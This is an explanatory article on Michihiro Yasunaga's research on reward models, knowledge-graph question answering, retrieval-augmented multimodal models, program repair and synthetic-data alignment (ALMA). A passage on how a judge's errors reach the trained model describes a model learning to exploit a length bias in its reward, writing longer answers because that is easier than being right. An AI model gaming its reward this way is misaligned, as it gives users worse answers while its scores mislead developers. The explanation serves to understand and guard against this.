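# Michihiro Yasunaga's research on reward models and multimodal language models

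## Yasunaga's career and public statements, and what a reward model does

Michihiro Yasunaga is a machine learning researcher who works on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. His early papers connected language models to outside sources of facts, and in later ones models generated some of their own training data. The latest paper he has led tests reward models, which score another model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Developers cannot pay a person to read every answer a model writes during training, so they use the reward model's scores in place of human judgement. If the reward model scores a worse answer higher, training favours that answer.

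### Career

Yasunaga studied computer science and mathematics at Yale, worked there as a research and teaching assistant, and graduated in 2019. He then did a PhD at Stanford under Percy Liang, Jure Leskovec and Christopher Manning. During his doctorate, he interned at Meta in 2022, working on models that handle images as well as text, and spent a few months at Google DeepMind in 2023, working on reasoning. In February 2024 he finished at Stanford and joined Meta as a research scientist. These dates come from the *Michi Y* entry in The Org, a business directory.

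Many descriptions still place Yasunaga at Meta because the apparent move to OpenAI came soon after a paper published from Meta. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, published in February 2025, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) gave their affiliation as FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory. According to The Org, "Michi Y." became a member of technical staff at OpenAI the following month, and by October 2025 Yasunaga was listing Meta as a former employer. The Org shortens the surname, but this is probably Yasunaga, because the entry matches Yasunaga's degrees, earlier employers and three Stanford academics. The identification does not rest on a statement by Yasunaga or OpenAI. The job title doesn't show what the work at OpenAI involves.

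The computer science bibliography dblp listed 41 conference papers and 47 preprints under *Michihiro Yasunaga* as of January 2026, with many works in both lists. The newest preprint dates from June 2025, three months after the apparent move. These totals overstate his output because they include some very large collaborations. For example, BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has more than 440 authors. His first-author papers are a better guide to his own research.

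### Public statements on alignment and risk

Yasunaga does not appear to have stated a view on AI risk in public, so his views on it are unknown. His talks are technical. *Reasoning with Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Question Answering* (2021), a talk in Japanese to an online colloquium, described a way of answering questions with the help of a database of facts. *Knowledge-Augmented PreTraining for Reasoning* (2023), his part of a conference tutorial, covered feeding such knowledge into a model during its first stage of training. Neither topic calls for an opinion on whether advanced AI is dangerous, so the lack of one in these talks does not suggest he is indifferent to the question.

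*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which Yasunaga co-wrote with 115 others, is a Stanford-led report on models that learn from broad data and that people then adapt to many uses. He led the section on healthcare and biomedicine. Leading one section does not commit him to what the others wrote, so it would be a mistake to quote the report's general warnings or policy suggestions as his.

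The technical papers do use the word "alignment", in a fairly narrow sense. Yasunaga and colleagues call good reward models essential for aligning language models, by which they mean bringing a model's answers into line with human preferences such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. Their safety tests concentrate on social bias and toxic content. Writers on AI risk often use "alignment" for a larger problem, whether a very capable system would pursue the goals its developers intended. The benchmark's six areas do not include this problem. The two problems are connected, since developers use reward models to shape what a system does, but the papers' statements about matching human preferences are not statements about the larger problem.

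### From a base model to an assistant

Yasunaga's recent papers deal with training that starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. A base model may have a lot of knowledge and still be awkward to use. If asked "What is the capital of Australia?", it may reply "Canberra", or it may continue with four more quiz questions, because that is what comes next on many web pages.

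Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect example prompts, pair each with a good response, and train the model further on these pairs. The model still learns by predicting the next piece of text, but that text is now a helpful answer to a request. After a few thousand good examples, a model will normally answer a question instead of continuing with more questions.

SFT has two limits. Somebody has to produce the good responses, which is slow and expensive when the task is hard. Each example also shows one acceptable answer without showing how much worse another would have been. If a user provides a painting and asks for a fairy tale based on it, many different tales would be acceptable, and copying one teaches the model little about what makes a tale good.

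Comparisons avoid some of this difficulty. Most people who could not write a good fairy tale can still say which of two they prefer. So developers have the model write two responses to the same prompt and ask a person to pick one. Each pick yields a preference triplet: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. People are too slow to judge the millions of responses a model may write in training, so developers use the triplets to train a reward model, which can then score new responses by itself.

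The standard way to turn picks into scores is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B, both to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap of 1 gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person would prefer A. A gap of 3 gives about 0.95, and equal scores give exactly 0.5. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability as 2 and 1, and a single score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

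Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The usual penalty for each triplet is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. In the example above, the penalty is only 0.31 if the person picks A, because the reward model already gave A the higher score. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and the training step makes a larger change, moving the two scores towards each other. Over many thousands of triplets, the scores come to reflect the annotators' preferences, including their mistakes. If tired annotators favoured confident answers without checking them, the reward model will learn to score confident answers higher.

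### Putting the scores to use

The simplest use of a reward model, best-of-n sampling, needs no further training. A developer has the language model write n responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. This improves answers but requires more generation. With n = 16, the model writes sixteen responses and the user sees only one. Developers can also use the winning responses in SFT, so that the model learns to produce such answers at the first attempt.

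Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, changes the model more directly. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers repeat this many times. They generally subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its SFT version, so that the quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × (distance from the SFT model).

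The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A very large β leaves the model almost unchanged, while a β near zero lets it move towards any text that scores well, even text that no person would like.

### Scoring heads and judges

Yasunaga and colleagues describe two common ways to build a reward model. One adds a scoring head (they call it a regression head) to a language model. This small component turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. Developers then train the whole model on preference triplets with the formula above. Because each response gets its own number, the rankings are always consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

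The other way is to use an ordinary language model as a judge, with a prompt that contains the question, one or more answers, and an instruction to give a score or name the better answer. A judge needs no scoring head or special training, and it can write out its reasons before giving a verdict. However, a judge that compares answers two at a time may give inconsistent results, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. Its verdict may also change with the order in which the answers appear, so Yasunaga and colleagues put each pair in random order before giving it to the judge.

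Their benchmark, *Multimodal RewardBench*, focuses on judges, partly because anyone with access to a suitable model can make one. These models are vision-language models (VLMs), which take text and images as input and produce text. Typically, a user might provide a photograph of some ingredients and ask what to cook with them. The VLM has to recognise the ingredients both to answer and to judge between two suggested answers. If it mistakes a courgette for a cucumber when answering, it will probably do the same when judging, and may then mark down the answer that identified the vegetable correctly. A stronger VLM is a better judge only to the extent that it recognises what the weaker one missed.

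The natural measure for either kind of reward model is its accuracy on preference triplets. This is the share of triplets in which the model picks the preferred response, and random guessing would score about 50%.

### How a judge's errors reach the trained model

In this kind of training, the score is the model's only guidance. The model has no access to the human opinion that the score is meant to predict, so if the judge gives an answer a high score by mistake, the model gets the same reward as if the answer had deserved it.

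Some arithmetic shows how much this can cost. Suppose that the true quality of a model's responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a judge reports the true quality plus a random error of the same typical size. Shown two responses at random, this judge picks the better one 75% of the time. That is a little above the 72% that Yasunaga and colleagues measured for the best judges they tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which newer models have since replaced. (The comparison is loose, since the pairs in a benchmark are not random draws from one model.)

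In best-of-16, a perfect judge would select responses that are on average 1.77 above the ordinary level. The 75% judge selects responses that are only 1.25 above it, yet the scores it gives them average 2.50. The scores are too high because the top-scoring response is likely to be one that the judge overrated. Best-of-16 still helps, but a developer who looked only at the scores would think the improvement was twice its real size.

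Random errors in a judge's scores do less harm in reinforcement learning than errors that always point the same way, because random errors partly cancel when the updates average over many responses. If a judge adds a full point to any long answer, a short, correct answer worth 2 still scores 2, while a long, wrong answer worth 1.5 scores 2.5. By the formula, these scores imply a 62% chance that a person would prefer the wrong answer. The model can get the same bonus on every prompt, and writing longer answers is much easier to learn than being right, so it learns to write longer answers. The penalty for drifting from the SFT model slows this down, but it also slows useful changes, because it measures only how far the model has moved, not whether it has improved.

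Human checks can catch such a habit once it is visible, but they become less reliable as answers get harder to assess, and those are the answers developers most want a model to judge. Human labels cost money, so developers still have a strong incentive to rely on model judges. In 2024, Yasunaga led work at Meta on ALMA, a method for aligning a model with very few human labels.

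## Giving language models outside knowledge, 2021 to 2024

Before he turned to reward models, Yasunaga spent most of his doctorate studying how to give language models facts they had not learned or had learned badly.

A language model stores facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge is incomplete, because the model may barely learn a fact that appears on only a few web pages. It is also hard to update. If a country elects a new president, the weights have no entry for a developer to correct, and the model will probably keep giving the old name until it is retrained. Image generators have the same problems with what things look like. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Modeling*, Yasunaga, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2022) gave the example of the Eiffel Tower, whose shape has to be stored in the weights along with the shape of everything else a user might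 want in a picture. Covering more of the world this way takes larger models and more training data.

The alternative is to keep some facts outside the model. One option is a knowledge graph, a database that records facts as named relations (edges) between entities (nodes), such as Paris – in – France. A program can follow these links from one fact to the next, but it will find only what somebody put in the graph. Another option is a collection of ordinary documents. In retrieval augmentation, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, so correcting a fact can be as simple as editing a document.

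Yasunaga tried both. The models were tiny by current standards and their scores are outdated, but the comparisons between them still show which components helped.

### QA-GNN: adding the question to the graph

In *QA-GNN*, Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021) combined a knowledge graph with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that reads text but does not write it. For everyday questions they used ConceptNet, a common-sense graph with about 800,000 nodes and 2.5 million edges. One of their multiple-choice questions asks what a round brush is an example of if it is "not used for hair". The choices include "hair brush" and the correct answer, "art supply".

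QA-GNN handles each answer choice separately. It matches words in the question and the choice to nodes in the graph, such as "round brush", "hair" and "art supply". It then extracts these nodes, the nodes on short paths between them (up to two links), and the links connecting them.

Much of this material is irrelevant. For example, a search from "bank" may bring in "river bank" when the question is about money. QA-GNN therefore appends each node's name to the question and answer, and uses the language model to compute the name's probability in that position. It keeps the 200 highest-scoring nodes and stores each score with its node.

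The next step adds one new node for the question and answer together. The language model supplies its starting vector (a list of numbers), and edges connect it to the entities that the question and answer mention. A graph neural network, or GNN, then updates every node in several rounds of what researchers call message passing:

new h(t) = h(t) + f( sum over s of α(s,t) × m(s,t) ).

Here h(t) is the vector for node t, and m(s,t) is a message from a neighbouring node s, which depends on s's vector and the type of relation between s and t. The weight α(s,t) sets how much the message counts, and f is a small neural network. The sum also includes a message from t to itself. After one round, a node's vector reflects its neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours. QA-GNN runs five rounds. Because the question is also a node, information passes from the question to the graph and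 back. The system then combines the language model's vector, the question node's vector and a summary of the graph into a score for each answer, and selects the choice with the highest score.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, QA-GNN got 73.4% right, compared with 68.7% for RoBERTa alone and 71.1% for the best earlier graph method. Yasunaga and colleagues emphasized negation. In one example, RoBERTa answered "hair brush" whether or not the question contained "not", whereas QA-GNN changed its answer correctly. QA-GNN still failed on a question with two negations. On questions with negation, QA-GNN got 58.8% right, compared with 54.2% for RoBERTa, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers removed the edges between the question node and the graph.

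Connecting the question to the graph helped, but it improved results on questions with negation by almost the same amount as on questions overall. Questions with negation therefore remained about 15 points harder than the average question, as they had been for RoBERTa.

### GreaseLM: repeated exchange

QA-GNN adds the whole question to the graph as a single vector and passes no information from the graph back to the individual words. In *GreaseLM*, Zhang, Bosselut, Yasunaga and colleagues (2022) tried a closer connection between the text and the graph.

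A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector for every token (a word or part of a word). GreaseLM changes only the upper layers. It adds one special token to the text and one special node to the graph. In each upper layer, the language model updates the tokens and the GNN runs a round of message passing. A small network then mixes the vectors of the special token and the special node and gives each a new vector. The other tokens and nodes pick up the mixed information in the next layer. The text and the graph exchange information only through this pair, but they do so several times, so a word such as "unlikely" can affect how the GNN treats a concept partway through the process.

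GreaseLM scored 74.2% on CommonsenseQA, 0.8 points above QA-GNN. QA-GNN's score varied by about 0.9 points between runs, so this is weak evidence that the closer connection helped. On MedQA, a set of four-choice practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GreaseLM scored 38.5% and QA-GNN 38.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Reasoning or counting?

Both papers presented the GNN as a way of reasoning over facts. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether it was doing anything that complex. They used a pruning method to find which parts of QA-GNN and two earlier systems they could remove without losing accuracy. Much of what they tested was unnecessary, including the vectors that identify each node's concept.

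They then built a much simpler replacement, the Graph Soft Counter. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the type of relation and on whether the nodes at its ends come from the question, the answer or elsewhere. It sums these numbers along the edges twice and adds the total to the language model's own score for the answer. The counter has about 3,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph module. It scored 74.5% on CommonsenseQA, higher than QA-GNN and slightly higher than GreaseLM. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it scored 86.7% when the language model also had the relevant science facts as text, compared with 84.8% for GreaseLM and 82.8% for QA-GNN.

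This is a serious problem for the claim about reasoning. The counter has no information about which concepts an edge joins, so it can do little more than give higher scores to answers with more links of the right types to the question. It also can't detect negation. Removing "not" from the round-brush question leaves the entities and edges unchanged, so the counter's total stays the same and any change in the answer has to come from the language model. The counter could beat QA-GNN despite these limits only if the tests rarely required anything better from the graph.

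*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) had already raised a similar doubt about the systems that preceded QA-GNN. Its experiments altered every edge in the graph. Under some kinds of alteration, two graph-based systems stayed accurate even though the graph kept little of its original meaning. Under another kind, they performed worse than with no graph. So the graph did affect the answers, but often not through the facts in it.

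### DRAGON: the graph in pretraining

QA-GNN and GreaseLM learn to use the graph from a few thousand exam-style questions, which may be too few to teach anything subtle. *Deep Bidirectional Language-Knowledge Graph Pretraining* (Yasunaga, Bosselut and colleagues, 2022) adds the graph to pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from raw data. Its model, DRAGON, has the same architecture as GreaseLM.

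Each training example pairs a passage from a book with a matching piece of ConceptNet. The program hides 15% of the tokens and 15% of the edges, and the model predicts both. Suppose the passage mentions that a round brush works on hair, and the hidden words are "art supplies". A path in the graph from "round brush" to "art supply" helps the model fill in the words, and the remark about hair helps it restore a missing edge between "round brush" and "hair".

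DRAGON predicts edges by scoring possible facts. It represents the first entity, the relation and the second entity as vectors, multiplies the three vectors element by element, and adds up the results. Training raises this score for hidden true edges and lowers it for random false ones. It minimises the sum of the error on hidden words and the error on hidden edges.

Yasunaga and colleagues reported that DRAGON gained about 5 points on average, and about 10 on questions with long contexts or several reasoning steps. On their nine common-sense tests, DRAGON's average works out to 75.3%, compared with 70.9% for a RoBERTa model given the same amount of extra training on the same text. GreaseLM, which adds the graph only after pretraining, averaged 72.8%, so including the graph in pretraining added about 2.5 points.

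The table compares DRAGON with the earlier methods on two of these tests, this time without the extra science facts for OpenBookQA. The counter's scores come from Wang and colleagues, and the others come from the DRAGON paper.

| System | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no graph | 68.7 | 64.9 |
| QA-GNN | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| GreaseLM | 74.2 | 66.9 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 74.5 | 70.3 |
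| DRAGON | 76.0 | 72.0 |

DRAGON beats the edge-counting model, though by less than two points on each test and after a week of additional training on eight GPUs. Its gain on questions with negation is more impressive, and is unlikely to come from counting edges. On such questions from the two tests' development sets, DRAGON scored 75.2%, while QA-GNN and GreaseLM both scored 65.1%.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the facts mattered more than the graph structure. The researchers turned the edges into plain sentences, added them to the text and trained an ordinary language model on the result, without a GNN. This version scored 74.7% on CommonsenseQA and 70.1% on OpenBookQA, achieving roughly three quarters or more of DRAGON's improvement over RoBERTa.

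DRAGON was also limited in practice because, like RoBERTa, it could choose between answers but could not write one. The paper appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and interest soon moved to models that generate text.

### LinkBERT: learning from hyperlinks and citations

For medical questions, DRAGON started from BioLinkBERT, a language model that Yasunaga had built earlier the same year. BioLinkBERT scored 44.6% on MedQA without a knowledge graph, about 7 points above the previous best. Adding QA-GNN or GreaseLM raised its score by half a point or less, while DRAGON reached 47.5%.

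*LinkBERT* (Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang, 2022) makes use of the links that documents already contain. The paper gives the example of the Tidal Basin, a reservoir in Washington. Its Wikipedia article mentions the National Cherry Blossom Festival and links to the festival's own article, which explains that the event celebrates a gift of Japanese cherry trees. A reader of both articles can work out which trees to expect at the Tidal Basin. A model trained on only one page at a time has less chance to make the connection.

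LinkBERT modifies the training of BERT, an influential language model from 2018. Each of BERT's training inputs contains two segments of text, and the second either continues the first or comes from a random document. LinkBERT adds a third option, a segment from a document that the first one links to. The model fills in hidden words, as BERT does, and also predicts whether the two segments are contiguous, linked or random. Pages with very many incoming links, such as Wikipedia's article on the United States, would crowd out the rest. To prevent this, the more incoming links a linked page has, the less likely the program is to pick it.

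The gains were largest on questions that needed more than one document. HotpotQA tests this and is scored by F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The smallest LinkBERT scored 54.6, against 49.8 for a BERT of the same size, and the largest scored 80.8 against 78.1. The gains also depended on how documents were linked. With random links in place of hyperlinks, the small model did no better than BERT. With links between pages that use similar words, it gained almost nothing on HotpotQA but improved clearly on some other tests.

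BioLinkBERT applies the same method to abstracts of medical papers, with citations as the links. A question might describe a patient with pancreatic cancer and a swollen leg and ask for the right test. This cancer can cause a blood clot in the leg, according to one paper, which cites another on how doctors check for such clots with ultrasound. Training on the two together gives the model both steps at once.

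BioLinkBERT raised the best score on BLURB, a collection of 13 biomedical language tests, from 81.1 to 84.3. A version the same size as the previous best model scored 83.4, so most of this gain came from the citation links. On MedQA, the same-size version improved the score only from 38.1% to 40.0%. The remaining 4.6 points came with a model three times larger, so the headline gain of 7 points overstates what the links contributed.

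LinkBERT also leaves half of the original problem unsolved. The model learns more facts, but they are still stored in its weights, where they go out of date.

### RA-CM3: retrieving pictures as well as text

Yasunaga and colleagues took the opposite approach with RA-CM3, which they began at Meta and published at a conference in 2023. It keeps the documents outside the model and looks them up when needed. Researchers had already done this for text, but RA-CM3 was the first such system that could both retrieve and produce a mixture of text and images.

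RA-CM3 has two parts, a retriever and a generator. The retriever uses CLIP, an existing model that turns text and images into comparable vectors. Given a caption, it searches 150 million captioned images for those with the closest vectors. It skips near-duplicates because extra copies of a picture give the generator no new information. The generator is a version of CM3, a model that treats an image as a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it can continue a document with either words or a picture. RA-CM3 places the retrieved documents before the user's prompt, and the generator continues from there. During training, the generator received zero, one or two retrieved documents at a time, so it learned to work with or without them.

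The main tests used MS-COCO, a standard set of photographs with human-written captions. FID, the measure for images, compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. RA-CM3 scored 15.7, against 29.5 for the same generator without retrieval and about 28 for OpenAI's DALL-E, which was more than four times larger. CIDEr, the measure for captions, measures agreement with human captions, and higher is better. RA-CM3 scored 89.1, against 71.9 without retrieval. Training RA-CM3 took five days on 256 GPUs, which was less than 30% of the computation that DALL-E needed.

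Other models scored better than RA-CM3 even then. Google's Parti, with 20 billion parameters to RA-CM3's 2.7 billion, had an FID of 7.2, and the largest version of DeepMind's Flamingo scored 103 on captions. Retrieval without a generator got an FID of 18.0 for images and scored 84.1 on captions, so search alone could provide much of the improvement.

The generator earns its place on requests that no stored picture satisfies. Asked for a French flag on the moon, models without retrieval tended to draw an American one, presumably because that is the flag their training pictures showed there. With pictures of the French flag and of the moon in its input, RA-CM3 could combine them. It had also become better at learning from examples in general. Shown one picture each of "animal X" and "animal Y", it labelled new pictures correctly 78% of the time, while the version without retrieval managed 53%,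 close to chance. (Yasunaga later tried analogical prompting, in which a language model writes its own examples instead of retrieving them.)

In these experiments, RA-CM3 retrieved from its own training data. That makes the comparison fair, since retrieval gave it nothing that the other version had not seen in training. But the main tests therefore did not show whether the system could use new facts, which is one of the best reasons to have an outside store.

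Yasunaga returned to mixed text and images as a co-author of *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024). *Transfusion* trained a single model to predict text token by token and to produce images by gradually removing noise. This avoids the loss of detail that comes from turning pictures into tokens.

### What is still in use

Retrieval has lasted better than the graph modules. *Fusing Knowledge and Language* (2025) describes systems that fetch facts from a knowledge graph and put them in the model's prompt. This resembles the plain-sentence version of DRAGON, but a modern model can use the sentences without special training. *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026) describes other systems in which the language model acts as an agent and chooses which links in the graph to follow. QA-GNN used a fixed search and a GNN for this.

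GNN-RAG, a newer method, still uses a GNN to reason over the graph, and combines this with a language model's ability to understand text. Another approach restricts the words a model can produce so that its reasoning follows paths that exist in the graph. *Large Language Models Meet Text-Attributed Graphs* (2025) covers this approach alongside DRAGON.

Researchers still disagree about whether using a graph is worth the added effort. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) calls retrieval over graphs the most consequential use of graphs with language models, because it addresses the models' tendency to make unsupported claims. But *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) notes that graph-based retrieval frequently does worse than ordinary document retrieval on real tasks, and proposes a benchmark to test when graphs help.

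## Models trained on data they make themselves, 2020 to 2024

Alongside his work on outside knowledge, Yasunaga looked for ways to train models without paying people to write examples. The usual substitute is synthetic data, which a model or another program produces. It is cheap, but it may contain mistakes or differ from the data the model will handle in use, so developers need a way to check it. Yasunaga first worked on this problem with computer code, which a compiler can check. A compiler translates a program into a form that a computer can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language.

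### DrRepair: breaking programs on purpose

A model can learn to repair code from pairs of broken and fixed programs. Few such pairs exist, but working programs are plentiful online, and breaking one is easy. Yasunaga and Liang (2020), in *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback*, collected 310,000 working programs from a site for programming contests. Their software generated versions of these programs with one to five random changes each, such as deleting a bracket or changing a variable's type, and kept the versions that no longer compiled. This gave them about 1.5 million extra training pairs.

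Their system, DrRepair, takes a broken program and the compiler's first error message, picks a line to change and writes a replacement. The message can point to the wrong line. In one example, the compiler reported an error on line 9, where the program tried to get the size of "a", but the mistake was on line 5, which declared "a" as a single character instead of a string. DrRepair therefore builds a graph that links every occurrence of a symbol across the code and the message, and a graph neural network passes information along the links.

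The main test was DeepFix, a set of 6,971 broken programs by students in an introductory course. DrRepair got 68.2% of them to compile, compared with 45.3% for the best earlier system. Most of the gain came from the error messages, which the earlier systems did not use. A basic version of DrRepair repaired 62.5% with the messages and 34.0% without them. Adding the graph raised the score to 66.4%, and adding the contest programs raised it to 68.2%. A version that connected every symbol to every other scored 66.0%, almost the same as with the hand-designed graph.

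Artificial errors can also be misleading as a test. The basic version without messages repaired 70.8% of them, practically the same as the version with messages, but did much worse than that version on the students' real mistakes.

### Break-It-Fix-It: learning to make realistic mistakes

Human errors have patterns that random changes don't reproduce. In Python code from GitHub, for example, people left out a parenthesis about ten times as often inside other parentheses as elsewhere. In *Break-It-Fix-It*, Yasunaga and Liang (2021) trained a second model, the breaker, to make realistic errors for training the repair model, or fixer.

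The method needs a fixer trained on random errors, a collection of real broken code without corrections, and a critic. The critic is a compiler or, for Python, a parser, which checks only that code is grammatical. One round has four steps:

1. The fixer tries to repair the real broken code, and the critic keeps only the successful repairs.
2. The breaker trains on these pairs in reverse, so it learns to turn the repaired code back into the broken original.
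3. The breaker damages a large amount of good code, and the critic discards any result that is still valid.
4. The fixer trains on the pairs from steps 1 and 3.

The line `raise ValueError, "duplicate"` was valid in Python 2 but is an error in Python 3. The initial fixer corrected 61% of errors of this type. The breaker learned from these corrections how to introduce the same mistake into other working code. After two rounds of training, the fixer corrected 99%.

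On GitHub-Python, a test set of 15,000 broken snippets, the fixer's overall success rate rose from 62.0% to 88.0% after one round and 90.5% after two. More training on random errors alone got it only to 63.3%. Without the breaker it still reached 88.6%, so most of the gain came from practising on real broken code. The breaker mattered more when such code was scarce. With a tenth of the real examples, the full method scored 86.7%, against 78.5% without the breaker. On DeepFix, two rounds improved DrRepair from 66.1% to 71.7%. (DrRepair's starting score is lower here because this test used only a fifth of the broken programs.)

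Without the critic, the score on GitHub-Python fell to 84.0%. But a repair counted as a success if the code parsed and differed from the original by fewer than five tokens, so the critic could accept a repair that deleted a short faulty instruction the program needed. Yasunaga and Liang acknowledged that it is hard to check automatically whether a repair preserves the code's meaning.

### Analogical prompting: examples without a check

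No compiler can check the answers to most questions people ask a language model. While at Google DeepMind, Yasunaga worked on a method in which the model writes its own examples and uses them immediately, without any check. Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this analogical prompting in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*. The method changes only the prompt and does not train the model, so the examples do not affect later conversations.

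The prompt has the model recall a few relevant problems, explain their solutions, and then solve the new one. In one test question, an airline crew of six receive three steak meals and three fish meals at random, and the model must find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 first wrote and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls from a container without putting them back. It then applied the same method to the meals and got the correct answer, 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

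The usual alternative to analogical prompting is to put a fixed set of human-written solutions in the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored 77.8% with analogical prompting on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 76.7% with the fixed examples. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems of many kinds, it scored 37.3% against 34.9%. For programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, the model also wrote a short tutorial on the relevant ideas before its examples, and it solved 15% at the first attempt, against 11% with fixed examples. Weak models gained little or nothing, because they could not write useful examples.

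Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, questioned whether the examples had to be relevant. They asked GPT-3.5 to write unrelated ones, including questions about biology. The score on GSM8K was 75.3% with the biology examples and 71.5% with relevant ones. Unrelated examples also did better on MATH. But on five other reasoning tasks, relevant examples had the highest average, 63.2%, compared with 61.9% for the next best.

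Wrong solutions explain at least part of this. Qin and colleagues checked some of the maths examples by hand and found that 62% of the relevant ones had correct solutions, compared with 86% of randomly chosen maths problems. A relevant example for a hard problem tends to be hard too, so the model gets it wrong more often. They concluded that accuracy matters more than relevance.

Their follow-up suggests that relevance can matter once the solutions are right. When they replaced the model's answers in the examples with mostly correct ones from GPT-4, the model scored 44.4% on MATH with relevant examples and 40.0% with random maths problems. On GSM8K, the two kinds of examples worked about equally well. The original idea may be sound for harder problems, but it needs a check like the one in Break-It-Fix-It.

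### ALMA: 100 million responses from 9,000 labels

*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024), short for Alignment with Minimal Annotation, applies the same cycle of generating, checking and training to a general assistant, using a language model as the judge. The researchers started from Meta's Llama 3 8B Base, which has 8 billion parameters. They aimed to match Llama 3 8B Instruct, the assistant Meta had made from that model using what the researchers estimated were millions of human annotations.

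They used only 9,000 labelled examples. Of these, 5,000 were prompts with good responses, used for SFT. The other 4,000 were scores from 0 ("unusable") to 10 ("outstanding") that human annotators gave to two responses for each of 2,000 prompts.

Training on the 5,000 examples turns the base model into a rough first assistant. Ten rounds of feedback follow. Each round takes 50,000 new prompts and samples 200 responses to each. The judge scores the responses, and the best one for each prompt is added to the training data. The researchers then retrain from the base model on everything collected so far, because continuing from the latest model could carry over its flaws. After ten rounds and 100 million sampled responses, the training set contains about 505,000 examples. The whole process took about five days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips.

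The prompts are synthetic too. The base model received three to five of the original prompts and wrote another in the same style. Repeating this produced 100 million different prompts, but too many were common requests, such as a plan for a three-day trip to Seattle, and too few were long or specialised. The researchers therefore grouped similar prompts into a million clusters. In each round, they picked 50,000 clusters and took one unused prompt from each. If one cluster had 5,000 travel requests and another had five questions about blood tests, random sampling would choose travel a thousand times as often, while this method would give the two clusters the same chance. In a comparison after one round of feedback, this method raised the average benchmark score from 7.79 to 7.89.

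The responses come from three versions of the model. One is the latest version, and the other two are first assistants that the researchers trained on the same 5,000 examples with different random starting points. The first feedback round uses only these two. The latest version usually gives better answers, but using it alone reinforced some invented facts and lowered scores in science. The first assistants are more varied and stay closer to the facts in the original examples. Using all three versions raised the overall score only slightly, from 7.53 with the latest alone to 7.55.

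### How ALMA's judge scores a response

The judge is the same base model, fine-tuned on the 4,000 human scores. At first it gave whole numbers, which are too coarse for picking one response out of 200, since many may get a 9. The researchers therefore used the probability that the judge assigns to each possible score:

score = sum over s from 0 to 10 of s × P(s).

If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 8, 9 and 10, the result is 1.6 + 4.5 + 3.0 = 9.1. Another response with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 gets 9.3. A judge that reported only the most likely whole number would give both responses a 9.

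This change raised the judge's accuracy from 66.9% to 84.6% on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge gives the better of two text responses a higher score. Some of the gain probably comes just from breaking ties. The change needs no extra training and hardly any extra computation, so it is one of the most useful ideas in the paper.

In the next step, self-distillation, the judge scored 20,000 synthetic responses and then trained on its own scores. This raised its accuracy to 86.3%, with nearly all the improvement in reasoning. The scores contained no new human judgement, so the training presumably made the judge apply what it had already learned more consistently.

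On RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, an Nvidia paper on training reward models, called this category likely the most relevant for improving models that are already good. ALMA's judge has to make similar fine distinctions when many of the 200 responses are good. The judge can still help by avoiding bad responses, but it may often miss the best one.

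ALMA also uses less feedback than it could, because its judge produces only a number. Yasunaga and Liang had argued in their DrRepair paper that detailed feedback, such as an error message, can be much more informative than a single number. ALMA's researchers found that having the judge write out its reasoning first worked about as well, but combining that with fine-grained scores would have taken far more computation.

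### Results and what the authors concluded

The table gives average scores on five sets of test prompts from two graders, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Armo, an openly available reward model. The last column comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length.

| Model | GPT-4o score | Armo score | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base, with three examples in the prompt | 4.00 | 3.95 | 1.1 |
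| ALMA after SFT only | 7.94 | 7.78 | – |
| ALMA after ten feedback rounds | 8.22 | 8.34 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.25 | 8.41 | 22.9 |

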